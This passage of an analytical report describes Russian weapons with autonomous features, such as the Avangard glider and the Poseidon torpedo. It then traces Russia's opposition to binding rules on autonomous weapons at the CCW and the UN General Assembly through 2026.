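The Avangard is a glider that separates from a ballistic missile and maneuvers toward its target at hypersonic speed. Its lead designer, Herbert Efremov, said in 2020 that it calculates its route before launch and that the route is a "surprise for everyone", including the Russians who fire it. An unpredictable route would help against missile defenses, but the claim comes from the weapon's own designer. Even if the claim is true, people still select the target.

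CNA includes the Sarmat, an intercontinental missile, mainly because it can carry the Avangard. The fifth weapon, the Kinzhal, is an air-launched ballistic missile that can reportedly maneuver.

The Poseidon is a giant nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead to destroy coastal targets. Russian reports suggest that it uses complex navigation algorithms to follow the sea floor. CNA doubts that it needs advanced AI, because robots have planned their own routes for years and crossing an ocean is fairly simple unless the vehicle stays very close to the bottom. CNA still calls the Poseidon an autonomous nuclear drone, or "semi-autonomous at a minimum". If a person chooses the city or port before launch, the Poseidon is only semi-autonomous under the US definition.

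### Russia's position at the United Nations

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Russia took part but opposed binding rules, and it stayed away from the September 2020 meeting after trying to postpone it. According to CNA, Russia argued that the weapons have no agreed definition, that existing law already covers them, and that they do not yet exist.

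The first argument has some merit, since a vague ban could affect civilian robotics, but Russia could use the argument to delay talks indefinitely. The third argument was hard to reconcile with what officials said at home. Nadibaidze notes that Shoigu announced in 2021 that Russia had begun producing combat robots that could fight autonomously. She takes the contradiction as a sign that Russian officials were still debating the issue. They may also have changed their message to suit each audience, boasting to Russians about new weapons while avoiding restrictions abroad.

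The official line has changed little since then. In October 2025, Vorontsov called human control an "important limitation" but wanted each state to decide what form it takes (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). He said direct control "should not be the only option". He saw no convincing grounds for new prohibitions and said that weapons with AI could be more accurate than human operators. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia's position builds on principles that governments agreed in 2019 and on a Russian working paper of March 2024.

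Vorontsov also mentioned limits set by the person who plans an operation. Such limits resemble Zarudnitsky's idea of setting tasks for a robot, and they let Russia support human control while accepting weapons that choose their own targets. CNA had complained that nobody said where human control ends, and Russia's position at the UN is that every government may decide this for itself.

Russia accordingly voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2024, as its explanation of vote confirms (Russian Federation, 2024). The 2024 resolution passed in committee by 161 votes to 3 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and the next year's vote was 156 to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Russia also voted against a separate 2025 resolution on military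 AI, together with the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

CCW members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Most governments supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) recounts that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text commits governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves open whether it will be binding. The talks will continue until 2028,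 according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

Løvold clearly favors a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on reported remarks by delegates, but the weak final wording fits his description. CNA predicted in 2021 that Russia would keep opposing limits as long as autonomous systems remained a defense priority, and so far it has. CNA also wrote that only Russia was unwilling to cooperate even on defining such weapons and discussing a framework for them. By 2026 Russia was less isolated, because the United States was also working to weaken the text.
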